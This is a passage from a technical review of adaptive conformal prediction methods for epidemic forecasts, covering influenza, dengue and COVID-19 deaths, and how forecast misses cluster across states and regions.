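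The rule accounts for past misses only through those five errors. If relative errors keep growing, each new one exceeds the last five and the interval misses the outcome every time. ACI's interval would eventually contain the outcome, though it might have to be infinite to do so. Altieri and colleagues could not compare their rule with ACI, and none of the other studies here makes that comparison.

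### Correcting influenza forecasts from other seasons

Forecast errors for seasonal diseases can recur at the same time each year, and ACI does not use this pattern. If a model predicted too few cases every December, an analyst can correct this December's forecast in advance. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, applied this idea to 27 influenza forecasters from the FluSight Network, a group of teams that combined their forecasts.

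Their method starts from the probability that each past forecast assigned to values at or below the actual outcome. For a calibrated forecaster, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If only 75% of outcomes fell at or below a forecaster's 0.9 quantile, the method relabels that quantile as the 0.75 quantile and sets a higher 0.9 quantile. Applying the same correction at every level gives a new distribution whose quantiles cannot cross.

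Rumack and colleagues estimated the correction in two ways, with a smoothed version of the past frequencies and with a simple two-parameter curve. They averaged the two corrected forecasts with the original, using the weights that gave the best logarithmic score on the training seasons. Including the original forecast guards against overcorrecting when there is little data.

The correction for each forecast was trained on forecasts from nearly the same time of year in other seasons. For a week 6 forecast, this meant weeks 3 to 9 of the other seasons, in all locations. The time of year matters because cautious forecasters predict too little before the peak and too much after it, so a correction averaged over the whole season would mix the two errors and fix neither.

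The method assumes that the forecaster's errors this season will resemble those at the same time of year in other seasons. An early epidemic or a change to the model breaks this assumption, and a new disease has no earlier seasons to compare with.

The test covered nine influenza seasons, from 2010–11 to 2018–19, in ten US regions and nationally. For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, recalibration improved the average logarithmic score of nearly every forecaster. It also spread the probabilities almost evenly for all but two forecasters. Those two had scored worse than a forecast that gave every value the same probability. For forecasts of the season's start and the timing and height of its peak, recalibration improved only about three-quarters of the forecasters.

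An almost even spread implies that intervals at every level had close to the right average coverage, although Rumack and colleagues do not report interval coverage or width. Recalibration improved the network's combined forecast modestly, by about as much as making the forecast two days later would have.

The test also used information no forecaster could have had. Rumack and colleagues held out one season at a time and trained on all the others, so the correction for 2012–13 drew on seasons up to 2018–19. A team working in 2012 would have had only two earlier seasons. Still, their method is the only one here that tries to correct growth-phase errors before they occur. It could be combined with ACI, which would then have to deal only with how the current season differs from the others.

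### Dengue in Mexico and Malaysia

In *TREA-Net*, Shukla, Panja and colleagues (2026) predicted weekly dengue cases up to eight weeks ahead in 22 Mexican and 15 Malaysian states, using an adjustment that updates its list of errors but has no feedback from misses. They wanted to help places with short surveillance records, so they fitted the model to only the first 104 weeks of each country's data and tested it on the rest.

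One base forecaster was TiRex, a general time-series model already trained on other data. The other, TREA-Net, used a small network to correct TiRex's forecasts. The correction drew on a mechanistic model of how past cases, temperature and rainfall affect transmission. Shukla and colleagues trained the network on long dengue records from Colombia and Nicaragua.

Shukla and colleagues put 90% intervals around both forecasts with EnbPI, a sliding-window method whose proof requires stationary errors. Coverage was about 87% in Mexico and 81% in Malaysia with either base forecaster. They link the shortfall to a change in the data. Incidence was mostly low in the weeks before the test, while the test period had larger peaks and much larger errors.

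ACI's coverage guarantee would have applied here. With γ = 0.05 and results arriving eight weeks late, ACI can exceed its target number of misses by at most 9.2 in each state. Over the 159 forecast dates in the Malaysian test, that is 5.8 percentage points, so coverage could not have fallen below 84%. But ACI might have had to issue infinite intervals during the peaks to stay within this limit.

The width of the intervals also depended on the base forecaster. In Mexico, TREA-Net's intervals at eight weeks were 29.6% narrower than TiRex's, with about the same coverage. That difference is larger than most differences between adaptive methods that use the same forecasts. At one and two weeks TiRex had the narrower intervals, and in Malaysia there was little difference at any horizon. Shukla and colleagues did not test other ways of adjusting the intervals, so their results cannot show whether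 ACI would have kept TREA-Net's eight-week advantage in Mexico while improving coverage.

### Newer studies and direct comparisons

Most of the other recent disease studies also rely on past errors alone. *An explainable covariate compartmental model for predicting the spatio-temporal patterns of dengue*, a study of Sri Lanka, builds its 95% intervals from the most recent year of errors. *Epidemic-guided deep learning for spatiotemporal forecasting of Tuberculosis outbreak* (2025) uses weighted past errors to build intervals for prefectures in Japan and evaluates them from plots.

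*A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers* assumes normally distributed errors and estimates their spread over a moving window. For each model, the window is the shortest that gave at least 95% coverage in training. The method uses past coverage only to make this one choice, so the window stays the same length even if the errors grow during the test period, whereas ACI would keep adjusting.

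Direct tests of ACI are rarer. *Optimization-based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Forecasting* (2025) applies ACI, DtACI and conformal PID to weekly US influenza hospitalizations, one of five datasets, and adds its own optimization step to each method. It measures calibration, width and the worst regret over any window of a given length. Width matters because a method can be well calibrated and still produce unbounded sets, as probably happened in the county experiment.

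The comparison by Li and Rodríguez in the previous section is the most informative test of ACI on disease data. At a four-week horizon, ACI's coverage gaps exceeded ten percentage points. ACI performed much better in the four urban counties, where the horizon was one week and the feedback arrived the next day.

### Real-time use and growing epidemics

None of these experiments shows how well ACI's intervals would have performed if a health agency had published them each week. Altieri and colleagues did publish their intervals, but they evaluated them on death counts downloaded on June 21, 2020. The FluSight Network's teams produced their forecasts for past seasons retrospectively. Both sets of results may therefore look better than they would have in real time.

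Tuning is less of a concern for the online methods. Gibbs and Candès used the same eight step sizes for COVID-19 as for stock prices, and Susmann and colleagues set their data-dependent constants on the warm-up season. Altieri and colleagues settled most of their choices before May 10, so their second period is close to a fair test. However, they later changed how they weighted the two models and prevented predicted death counts from falling over time, and the second change improved the intervals.

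The main gap is coverage while an epidemic is growing. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* examined unadjusted forecasts. In 2022–23, the combined forecast's 95% intervals for hospital admissions covered 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead. From October to January, when admissions rose quickly and then peaked, only one model's 95% intervals covered more than 80% of outcomes. That model relied on human judgment and did not submit enough forecasts to be included in the full-season analysis.

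ACI's guarantee would not have helped much in that season. For 95% intervals four weeks ahead, with γ = 0.05, it allows up to 4.8 more misses than the nominal 5%. Coverage over a 30-week season could be as low as 79%, barely above what the combined forecast achieved without adjustment. All the extra misses could also fall in the weeks of growth.

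## Correcting COVID-19 death forecasts that ignore links between states

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani used conformal PID control to correct the forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths that the CDC used in its official communications. During the US wave of winter 2020–2021, the corrected intervals missed the actual number of deaths far less often than the original ones. The researchers' explanation is that most of the models behind the forecasts treated each state separately, so errors in other states could help predict later errors in California.

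### The ensemble and its scorecaster

The base forecaster was the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble, which combined forecasts from a large and changing number of teams (*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, 2022). Angelopoulos and colleagues corrected the 80% intervals of the ensemble's four-week-ahead forecasts from late 2020 to late 2022.

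The method corrects each end of the forecast interval separately. Suppose the ensemble's interval for a state is 600 to 1,000 deaths. The score for the upper end is the outcome minus 1,000, and the score for the lower end is 600 minus the outcome. If the scorecaster predicts an upper score of 250, the upper end moves to 1,250. If it predicts a lower score of −150, the lower end rises to 750. An integrator then adds a further correction for past misses. Because each end has its own score, the method can move an interval upward without making it much wider, which is the right correction for a forecaster that is always too low.

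The scorecaster was a linear quantile regression. To predict a score four weeks ahead in one state, it used the three latest scores, the three latest case counts and the three latest death counts from all 50 states. That makes 450 inputs, while the hub had collected fewer than 40 weeks of death forecasts by the end of 2020. An ordinary regression with so many inputs could fit the past perfectly and predict nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore minimized

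average pinball loss + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients),

which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They fixed λ at 10 and found that the results did not depend much on this choice.

### Ten weeks in California

During the winter wave, the ensemble's 80% intervals for California missed the observed death count in eight of ten consecutive weeks because the ensemble kept predicting too few deaths. The corrected intervals missed it in three of those weeks, which raised coverage from 20% to 70%.

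The difference is large, but it comes from only ten weeks. If the two methods were equally good and the weeks independent, the probability that the ensemble would be the one to miss in all five weeks when only one method missed would be 1/32. But successive four-week forecasts have overlapping errors, so the ten forecasts amount to about three independent ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues also chose a period in which the ensemble did very badly, and almost any other method would look better on weeks chosen that way.

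The study is also retrospective. Angelopoulos and colleagues set the integrator's constants by rules of thumb, and any further tuning using data from the winter wave would make the result too optimistic. Using revised case and death counts would have the same effect.

### Two years in three states

Angelopoulos and colleagues also report results for the whole period in California, New York and Texas. The target coverage is 80%, and widths are in deaths per week.

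| State | Intervals | Coverage | Longest run of misses | Median width | Average width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Ensemble | 82% | 6 | 512 | 625 |
| California | Corrected | 86% | 2 | 688 | 858 |
| New York | Ensemble | 78% | 8 | 249 | 310 |
| New York | Corrected | 85% | 3 | 440 | 472 |
| Texas | Ensemble | 75% | 7 | 482 | 556 |
| Texas | Corrected | 85% | 2 | 706 | 827 |

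The correction shortened the longest run of misses in every state, which matters to a hospital that can absorb one bad week but not seven in a row. It did not bring average coverage closer to the 80% target. In California and New York, the ensemble's coverage was within two percentage points of the target, while coverage of the corrected intervals was five or six points above it. In Texas, the correction moved coverage from five points below the target to five points above.

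The intervals also became wider, by an average of 37% in California, 52% in New York and 49% in Texas. If forecast errors were normally distributed with constant spread, Texas would have needed intervals only 25% wider to raise coverage from 75% to 85%. This comparison is rough because real epidemic errors have heavier tails, but it suggests that much of the extra width was added in weeks when it didn't help coverage.

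In California, too, the correction helped during the winter wave and mostly just widened the intervals at other times. Coverage rose from 82% to 86% over roughly 100 weeks, which means about four fewer misses. The ten winter weeks alone had five fewer, so in the remaining weeks the corrected intervals must have missed about as often as the ensemble's. Yet the median width rose by a third, and widening only the ten winter intervals, which were already wide, could hardly have caused that.

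Whether the wider intervals were better overall depends on the size of the misses. For an 80% interval, the interval score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside, and lower scores are better. California's intervals were 233 deaths wider on average, so its score would improve only if the average distance outside the interval fell by more than 23 deaths a week, or about 2,300 over the whole period. Spread over the eight winter misses, that is about 290 deaths each, which is plausible for a state of California's size in that winter. Angelopoulos and colleagues report neither the interval score nor the pinball loss, so it is unclear whether the score improved.

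New York and Texas add less evidence than two separate experiments would, because they went through the same national wave and their forecasts used the same ensemble and the same scorecaster inputs. All three states are also large. In a state with ten deaths a week, errors are mostly noise, and a scorecaster with 450 inputs could more easily make the forecasts worse.

### How errors elsewhere could give a warning

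Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that most of the ensemble's component models ignored dependence between states, for simplicity or to save computation. They propose that because most states entered the winter wave at similar times, the scorecaster could learn from the ensemble's mistakes in other states and correct the forecast for California in advance.

The error in a four-week-ahead forecast is known only four weeks later. Suppose the ensemble's forecasts for California start to be too low in week 1. The first error becomes known in week 5, after California has already received four bad forecasts. If every state enters the wave in the same week, the errors from other states also arrive in week 5 and give no earlier warning. If another state enters two weeks before California, its first large error arrives in week 3, in time to correct two of the four forecasts. Early warning therefore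 comes only from states that were hit earlier, and it is shorter when the gap between states is smaller.

Similar timing also lets data from many states reveal a shared bias sooner than California's own record can. A single outcome above the upper end of California's forecast interval is weak evidence of bias, since it happens 10% of the time even with perfect forecasts. But if outcomes exceed the upper end in 30 of 50 states, when the expected number is five, the upper quantiles are probably too low everywhere. Data from many states can also mislead, because a surprise that hit the whole country once may not recur in the next four weeks.

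This mechanism works whenever errors are similar across states, whether or not they come from ignoring links between states. The hub's national case forecasts suggest that other causes were at work, since they missed badly at turning points even though national data already include every state. Lopez and colleagues found that, for the forecasts made in January and December 2021, the reported counts fell within the 95% interval only at the one-week horizon. Failing to anticipate a new variant or changes in behaviour would produce errors in all states at once, even if every model accounted perfectly for travel between them.

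### No run without the other states

The experiment compares the raw ensemble only with the full controller. It does not test the controller without the scorecaster, or with a scorecaster that uses no data from other states, so it does not show that spatial information alone produced the improvement in California.

California's own data are another possible source of the correction. The scorecaster received the state's latest case counts, which rise before deaths do and arrive without the four-week delay. If the ensemble reacted too weakly to rising cases, a regression on California's cases alone could have corrected its forecasts. The penalty may even have favoured case counts if the inputs were not on a common scale. When counts are in the tens of thousands, a coefficient small enough to incur almost no penalty can still move the forecast by a hundred deaths.

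The rest of the controller may also have contributed. It widens the interval after California's own misses, but the four-week delay means this helps only in the later part of a ten-week stretch. Intervals that are a third wider in ordinary weeks will also catch some outcomes during a wave, whatever the reason for the extra width.

Three more runs would separate these effects: the controller without a scorecaster, the controller with a scorecaster that receives only California's data, and the ensemble's intervals widened by a constant percentage. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared versions with and without a scorecaster on stock prices and electricity demand, but not in the COVID-19 test. The comparison matters because a scorecaster can also make forecasts worse, as it did with the better base forecasters that Wu and colleagues tested.

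A later study by Ding and colleagues offers an indirect comparison. They corrected one hub team's (RobertWalraven-ESG) one-week-ahead forecasts of deaths in California from July 2020 to October 2022, which were also too low and too narrow. The multi-level quantile tracker, which used only the team's past errors in California, removed the downward bias and brought average coverage close to the target at all 23 quantile levels. A correction of this kind can evidently work without data from other states. But the feedback arrived after one week rather than four, and such a tracker achieves good average coverage almost automatically, so the result does not show how many misses the tracker would have prevented in the winter wave.

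### Neighbouring states in influenza forecasts

If links between states carry useful information, a forecaster could also include them in the base model, leaving less for a scorecaster to correct. Thivierge, Rumack and Townes (2024) tested this approach in *Does Spatial Information Improve Influenza Forecasting?*, using the percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness in each of the 50 states. They note that few models in the COVID-19 hub used spatial information and that most of those that did were mechanistic.

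Thivierge and colleagues' basic model predicts a state's percentage two weeks ahead from its three latest values. The spatial version adds two inputs for each bordering state, which record whether illness there rose, fell or stayed flat in each of the last two weeks. Another version uses the same two inputs for the US average instead. They fitted linear, quantile and Poisson regressions of each version, starting with data from five seasons and refitting every week through the 2015–16 to 2018–19 seasons. They used the quantile tracker to build intervals around all the forecasts. The study therefore keeps the online adjustment the same and changes only the base forecaster's inputs, which makes it a useful counterpart to the death experiment.

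On average, adding spatial information slightly improved the point forecasts and the weighted interval score (WIS) for the linear and quantile regressions. It did not help the Poisson regressions, and Thivierge and colleagues could not explain why. Information from bordering states helped about as much as the US average did. The researchers conclude that the gain probably comes from pulling each state's forecast toward the national trend rather than from infections crossing a particular border.

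The states that benefited from spatial information followed no regional pattern. Hawaii borders no other state, so Thivierge and colleagues assigned it California, Oregon and Washington as neighbours. Its weighted interval score consistently improved with spatial information in all three kinds of regression, although its point forecasts got worse when the model included the neighbours. Nebraska, which borders six states, consistently did worse with the spatial data.

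The number of inputs may explain part of this. A state with eight neighbours, such as Missouri, gets sixteen extra coefficients, while the US average adds two. The effect of adding neighbours also varied more between states than the effect of adding the average. A pooled model, with the same coefficients for every state, was too restrictive and did worse than repeating the last observed value.

The gain from spatial information also changed within seasons. In 2016–17, it was largest when influenza was most intense, and accuracy dropped sharply after the peak. A national trend is a good guide when all states are rising together, but not when they peak in different weeks. These results come from revised data on a seasonal disease whose epidemics follow a familiar pattern. Information from other states might be more valuable for a new virus.

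### A benchmark of spatial epidemic models

More elaborate models have not made better use of geography. *SpatialEpiBench* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) compares 14 forecasting methods, of which eleven receive a map showing which regions share a border and three do not. The eleven are mostly neural networks, some designed for traffic and some for epidemics. The comparison covers eleven datasets, nine of them on COVID-19 cases, tests, doctor visits or hospital admissions, and the forecasts look up to four weeks ahead. Each method was refitted every eight time steps on the latest 100 observations.

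The simplest of the three comparison methods repeats the last observed value. Every other method, spatial or not, beat it less than half of the time. Lyu and colleagues expected it to fail during outbreaks, when cases are rising and neighbouring regions might give early warning, but almost no method did better even then, and all of them strongly underpredicted. Models that take geography into account therefore make the same kind of error as the hub's ensemble did in California, which is further evidence that ignoring links between states was not the only cause of the ensemble's error.

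Lyu and colleagues then had an automated system, TusoAI, write and revise forecasting code for 24 hours with instructions to exploit shared borders. It tried more than 250 ways of doing so, and the final model beat the last observed value on six of the eleven datasets. They also removed every spatial component from this model, a kind of test that the death experiment lacks. Performance often improved, so the gains had come from better handling of time.

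These results are evidence against using shared borders as an input, but weaker evidence against using spatial information in general. Air travel connects California to New York more closely than a map of borders implies, and Lyu and colleagues did not test mobility data. One hundred observations are also few for training a neural network, particularly on weekly data. The benchmark also scores only point forecasts, and knowing that other states have severe outbreaks might justify a higher upper quantile even if it does not improve the point forecast.

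### Neighbouring states are hard to forecast together

Some evidence that the hub's forecasts missed spatial structure comes from the evaluation of case forecasts by Lopez and colleagues. They calculated each team's skill in each state, relative to the hub's baseline, and tested whether neighbouring states had similar skill. Their measure was Moran's I,

I = (n/W) × Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

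where xᵢ is the skill in state i, x̄ is the average over the n states, wᵢⱼ is a weight that is larger for states close to each other, and W is the sum of the weights. The value is near zero if skill has no geographic pattern and positive if neighbours resemble each other. For the ensemble it was 0.36, with a p-value of 0.001.

Lopez and colleagues read this as a possible sign that the forecasts did not fully account for spatial dynamics. They are right to be cautious, because COVID-19 spreads in space and would make skill similar in neighbouring states even if the models were good. The statistic also averages skill over the whole study period, so it shows only that some regions were harder to forecast than others. A scorecaster needs an error in one state this week to predict an error in another state later. A test of that would correlate the signed errors of different states' forecasts at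 different delays, using deaths rather than cases.

### Base forecaster or scorecaster?

Adding spatial data to the base forecaster can improve the whole forecast, including the median. The scorecaster in the death experiment moved only the two ends of the 80% interval, so it did not help planners who relied on the median. But a hub cannot rewrite the models of dozens of teams, and a scorecaster lets it use data from all states without the teams' cooperation. None of these studies compares adding spatial data to the base forecaster with adding the same data to the scorecaster.

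The influenza results suggest a simpler scorecaster that a hub could try. If the US average is as useful as the neighbours, the average of the latest errors across all states, each divided by the size of its forecast, might replace most of the 450 inputs. A regression could estimate the effect of this one input from a few dozen weeks of data, and running the scorecaster without it would show how much the other states contribute. The scorecaster would pick up a bias that most states share, as in the winter of 2020–2021, but would respond late to a wave that starts in a few states and spreads.

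## Coverage in each place and coverage across places together

Data from other states may have helped correct the death forecasts for California, but this kind of correction treats one state at a time. A national planner also needs to know how many states' intervals will miss in the same week. ACI does not control this number, even when it meets its coverage target in every state.

### Six weeks in which every state misses

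Suppose 50 states each run ACI with 80% intervals and γ = 0.05, and a national wave begins. For six weeks, the forecast errors in every state exceed all past ones, so every interval misses. Each state's level falls from 0.2 to −0.04, and then 24 weeks of hits bring it back to 0.2. Each state has had six misses in 30 weeks, which is 80% coverage. But all the states missed in the same six weeks, so coverage across states was zero in each of those weeks.

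The coverage proof allows this because it adds up the hits and misses of one state only. To describe less extreme cases, let n be the number of places and ρ the average correlation between the misses of two places in the same week. If misses are independent, ρ is 0, and if all places always miss together, it is 1. The variance of the weekly number of misses is the sum of n variances, each equal to α(1 − α), and n(n − 1) covariances, which average ρα(1 − α). The total is

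nα(1 − α)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 50 states and 80% intervals, the expected number of misses is ten a week, however correlated the misses are. The standard deviation of the weekly count is 2.8 if the misses are independent and 11.2 if each pair of states has a correlation of 0.3 between its misses.

That value of ρ is only an illustration, and it is fairly high. If forecast errors were normally distributed, the errors of two states would need a correlation of about two-thirds to produce it. It can also arise when forecasts are worse in all states during the same weeks. Suppose that in one week out of five each state's interval has a 64% chance of missing, and in the other weeks a 9% chance. The average miss rate is then 20%, and ρ is about 0.3.

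| | Independent misses | Shared bad weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage over time in each state | 80% | 80% |
| Average number of misses a week | 10 | 10 |
| Weeks with more than 16 misses | 1.4% | 20% |
| Weeks with no misses | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 140 |

Suppose each state stocks supplies up to the top of its interval, and a federal agency keeps a reserve for states that run out. While a wave is growing, most misses are outcomes above the interval, and those states need the reserve. If misses were independent, a reserve big enough for 16 states would almost always suffice. With shared bad weeks, it would fall short one week in five, when about 32 states need help. States could not rely on borrowing from each other in those weeks either, because most of them would be short.

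Including more places does not solve the problem. As n grows, the standard deviation of the share of places that miss approaches √(ρα(1 − α)), which is 22 percentage points here. If misses were independent, it would approach zero.

### Four kinds of coverage

ACI controls coverage over time in one place. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2022) call this longitudinal coverage in *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments*. They define cross-sectional coverage as the probability, at a given time, that the interval for a randomly drawn series contains its outcome. The example with shared bad weeks meets an 80% cross-sectional target as long as nobody knows in advance which weeks will be bad. But the intervals cover about 36% of states in a bad week and 91% in a good one, so a planner has to look at how the share of states covered varies as well as its average.

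Joint coverage is stricter because the intervals for all places must contain their outcomes at the same time. If misses are independent, 50 intervals need about 99.6% coverage each to reach 80% joint coverage. The rank rule of split conformal prediction requires at least 249 past weeks, nearly five years, to give a finite interval at that level. When places share bad weeks, joint coverage rises because hits cluster too, as the last row of the table shows. Joint coverage is therefore a poor target for a planner who can cope with five misses but not with thirty.

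Coverage of a national total also depends on how the states' errors are correlated. Suppose each of 50 states has an 80% interval, and the errors are normal with equal spread. Adding up the lower ends and the upper ends gives a national interval that is seven times too wide if the errors are independent, and 1.8 times too wide if their correlation is 0.3. If a forecaster assumes independence when the correlation is 0.3, the national interval is only a quarter of the right width, and its coverage is about 25% instead of 80%.

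In *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data*, Principato, Stoltz and colleagues (2024) treat regions and their national total together. They aim for the right coverage of each region and of the total separately, and make the intervals smaller overall by using the constraint that the regions add up to the total. Their theory assumes independent draws from one distribution, which they acknowledge time series usually violate. Their tests use simulated data.

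### Clustered misses in weather forecasts

The most direct evidence on how ACI's misses cluster comes from weather forecasting. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, ran online adjustments separately at every grid point of three global weather models. On average, coverage over time came within one percentage point of its target within days.

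Stanley (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, examined coverage on individual days. The forecasts were of near-ground temperature in 2,048 grid cells covering the globe, from six hours to ten days ahead, on 1,086 consecutive days. ACI ran separately in each cell and used each outcome only after it would have been known. Stanley calculated the share of the globe where the intervals contained the actual temperature each day, then divided the day-to-day variance of that share by the variance that independent cells would produce. When all cells have the same miss rate, this ratio equals the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ in the formula above, apart from an adjustment for the cells' different areas.

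| Method in each cell (target 90%) | Coverage, 1 day ahead | Index, 1 day ahead | Coverage, 10 days ahead | Index, 10 days ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed level | 89.7% | 3.9 | 89.3% | 6.5 |
| ACI, γ = 0.005 | 90.1% | 3.6 | 90.0% | 7.6 |
| ACI, γ = 0.02 | 90.0% | 3.7 | 90.0% | 8.4 |

ACI evened out miss rates across regions. At five days ahead, the fixed level left a few regions with coverage near 70%, while ACI's coverage was close to 90% almost everywhere. Misses still clustered under ACI, and the clustering grew with the forecast horizon. ACI had a higher clustering index at ten days, but this is only weak evidence that it made clustering worse, because the difference was not clear at other coverage targets.

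Coverage fell only slightly on bad days. At ten days ahead, ACI's intervals covered 86% of the globe or less on one day in twenty. An index of 7.6 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.004 between the misses of two cells, and most pairs of cells are far apart. US states in the same epidemic wave probably have more in common than grid cells on different continents, so their misses could cluster much more.

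Stanley also divided each day's errors by that day's average error before setting the intervals. This removed 81% to 92% of the excess variance, so most of the clustering came from days on which errors were large over much of the globe. No forecaster could do this in real time, because the average error is unknown until the outcomes are observed. Predicting the average error from the season and earlier errors reduced the index by 18% to 44%, but improved the interval score by at most 0.6%.

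These results come from a small neural network with no skill beyond about five days. Stanley repeated the test with the much more accurate operational forecast of the European weather centre, ECMWF. ACI with the larger step cut that forecast's index from 9.0 to 3.9 at six hours ahead but made little difference from one day onward. ACI can thus reduce clustering when errors change slowly and feedback arrives quickly, but epidemic forecasts several weeks ahead rarely meet these conditions.

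### National syphilis counts in Japan

Huang (2026), in *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, shows how much a small correlation can matter for a national total. Huang forecast weekly notifications of four diseases in Japan's 47 prefectures with a neural network that outputs a probability distribution for each count. The method does not use ACI, and it assumes that the prefectures are independent of each other given past counts.

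For syphilis from 2012 to 2024, the one-week-ahead 95% intervals covered 98% of outcomes in individual prefectures but only 83% of national totals. The average correlation between the standardized errors of two prefectures was 0.024, but with 47 prefectures this multiplies the variance of the total by roughly 1 + 46 × 0.024, or 2.1. The true standard deviation is therefore 45% larger than the model implies. With normal errors, that alone would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 82%.

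Huang then widened the national intervals with a correction that uses only earlier forecasts and never narrows an interval. Each week, the correction divides the national errors so far by the model's own standard deviation, takes the root mean square of the results, and multiplies the distance from the interval's centre to each end by that number.

| Disease | Average correlation between prefectures | National coverage (target 95%) | National coverage after widening |
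| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amebiasis | 0.009 | 92% | 95% |
| *E. coli* infection | 0.018 | 86% | 96% |
| Syphilis | 0.024 | 83% | 92% |
| Legionellosis | 0.029 | 81% | 93% |

The shortfall in coverage grew with the correlation. Widening the intervals to 1.2 to 1.5 times their original width removed most or all of the shortfall.

Holidays, as well as correlation, reduced the coverage of the national syphilis intervals. The intervals covered 41% of outcomes in the 63 weeks that included New Year, Golden Week or the Obon festival, because reporting dropped in all prefectures at once. They covered 87% in other weeks. Since holiday dates are known in advance, a forecaster could include them in the base model, which would be better than widening every interval.

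The widening has no coverage guarantee. ACI would provide one if a forecaster ran it on the national total as a 48th series, with its own level. This is probably the easiest way to get reliable national intervals from a hub's forecasts, since it requires no model of how the prefectures or states depend on each other. Running ACI on the total would not control how many local intervals miss at the same time.

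### Temporal quantile adjustment

Lin and colleagues designed temporal quantile adjustment (TQA) to improve coverage over time in each place while keeping cross-sectional coverage near its target. As in split conformal prediction, the margin is a quantile of the scores of many other series that were not used to fit the model. TQA adjusts which quantile it uses for each place based on that place's past errors. It produces a separate interval for each place rather than a joint set.

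The first version, TQA-B, ranks the places by their average recent error, with less weight on older errors. Places with large recent errors get a higher quantile and the rest get a slightly lower one, so the average level stays at α. With a 90% target, a place whose recent errors rank at the 95th percentile gets the 95th percentile of the other scores as its margin, and the place with the smallest recent errors gets about the 89th. The second version, TQA-E, updates each place's level after hits and misses, much as ACI does, and can also produce infinite intervals.

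The guarantees assume that the series are exchangeable. Under this assumption, with 100 calibration series and a 90% target, TQA-B has cross-sectional coverage of at least 88.8%, however badly it ranks the places. TQA-E keeps the long-run miss rate of every series at or below α, but its cross-sectional guarantee also requires that a place's error rank in one period does not help predict its rank in the next. *Conformal Predictions for Longitudinal Data* (2023) proves a cross-sectional guarantee for a related method, but only for long enough records.

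Of the three methods described here that use dependence, only TQA has been tested on disease data. Lin and colleagues predicted daily COVID-19 cases in UK regions in March 2022 from the previous day's cases. They used 100 regions for calibration and 80 for testing, with a 90% coverage target. The table shows results for the last 20 days.

| Method | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst-covered tenth of regions | Average width divided by coverage |
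| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split conformal | 90.3% | 64.4% | 0.83 |
| TQA-B | 90.8% | 70.0% | 0.83 |
| TQA-E | 91.7% | 82.4% | 1.17 |

Chance explains part of the low coverage in the worst regions. If every region's interval had a 90% chance of covering the outcome each day, independently of other days, the worst tenth of regions would still average about 77% coverage over 20 days. TQA-B therefore closed nearly half of the gap between split conformal prediction and this 77%, with almost no increase in interval width.

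TQA-E's result is harder to interpret. Its widths include infinite intervals, which Lin and colleagues replaced with twice the largest finite width. At their reported step size of 0.005, a region would need about 20 misses in its 30 days of data before an interval became infinite. That many misses does not fit well with 82% coverage in even the worst regions.

The main obstacle to using TQA in epidemic forecasting is that it needs scores that are usually not available in time. To set a region's interval for Tuesday, it uses the other regions' scores for that same Tuesday, but regions' outcomes usually arrive together. The method makes sense for hospital patients, because a new patient's tenth day can be compared with the tenth day of earlier patients. Same-day scores would also prevent many clustered misses in an epidemic, for the same reason that dividing by the day's average error worked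 in the weather study, but both are unavailable when the forecast is due. Lin and colleagues call their COVID-19 test idealized and its settings unrealistic. Gibbs and Candès instead used the previous day's scores in their pooled calibration for US counties.

Exchangeability is also a strong assumption to make about places. Lin and colleagues divided the regions at random, which makes them exchangeable by design. But the coverage guarantee then holds only on average over randomly drawn regions, so coverage can still be low in an unusually large or badly forecast region.

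### Relational conformal prediction

Conformal relational prediction (CoRel) learns which places' errors help to predict each other. Cini, Jenkins and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Conformal Prediction for Correlated Time Series*, feed the recent errors of all series into a graph neural network, a model that passes data along links between series. It learns the links from the errors, so nobody has to supply a map. For each series, the network predicts the quantiles of the next error, and adding these to the base forecast gives an interval. CoRel is a kind of scorecaster for many places at once, and like TQA it produces a separate interval for each place.

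CoRel's coverage guarantee does not require exchangeable data. Given everything observed so far, the probability that an interval contains its outcome is at least 1 − α minus the total variation distance between the network's estimate of the error distribution and the true distribution. Nobody knows the true distribution, so this bound cannot certify coverage in practice. A new variant could make the distance large. To adapt, CoRel can keep retraining a few parameters specific to each place while the rest of the network stays fixed.

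Cini and colleagues tested CoRel on road traffic, household energy use and air quality, but not on disease. They also ran the same network without links between series, a kind of comparison that the California death experiment lacked. The table shows interval scores for a 90% target, where lower is better.

| Data | Base forecaster | Score without links | Score with links | Coverage with links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
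| Traffic | Recurrent network | 33.9 | 25.6 | 88.8% |
| Traffic | Graph network | 30.1 | 26.9 | 88.5% |
| Energy | Recurrent network | 4.13 | 3.82 | 86.1% |
| Energy | Graph network | 3.84 | 3.82 | 85.0% |
| Air quality | Recurrent network | 111.2 | 109.8 | 87.5% |
| Air quality | Graph network | 112.9 | 112.6 | 88.0% |

The links helped most when the base forecaster had ignored them. This was clearer in a simulation, where adding links improved the score from 2.04 to 1.67 if the base forecaster treated each series separately, but left it at 1.66 if the forecaster already used them. This supports the idea that errors in other places can correct a forecast that ignores spatial dependence.

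Coverage was below target in every row, by up to five percentage points. CoRel may also need more data than epidemics provide. Cini and colleagues used 40% of each record to train the network on past errors, which would be about 40 weeks of a two-year record. CoRel can widen many intervals after errors grow in related places, but it does not limit how many intervals miss at once.

### Joint sets with a spatial covariance

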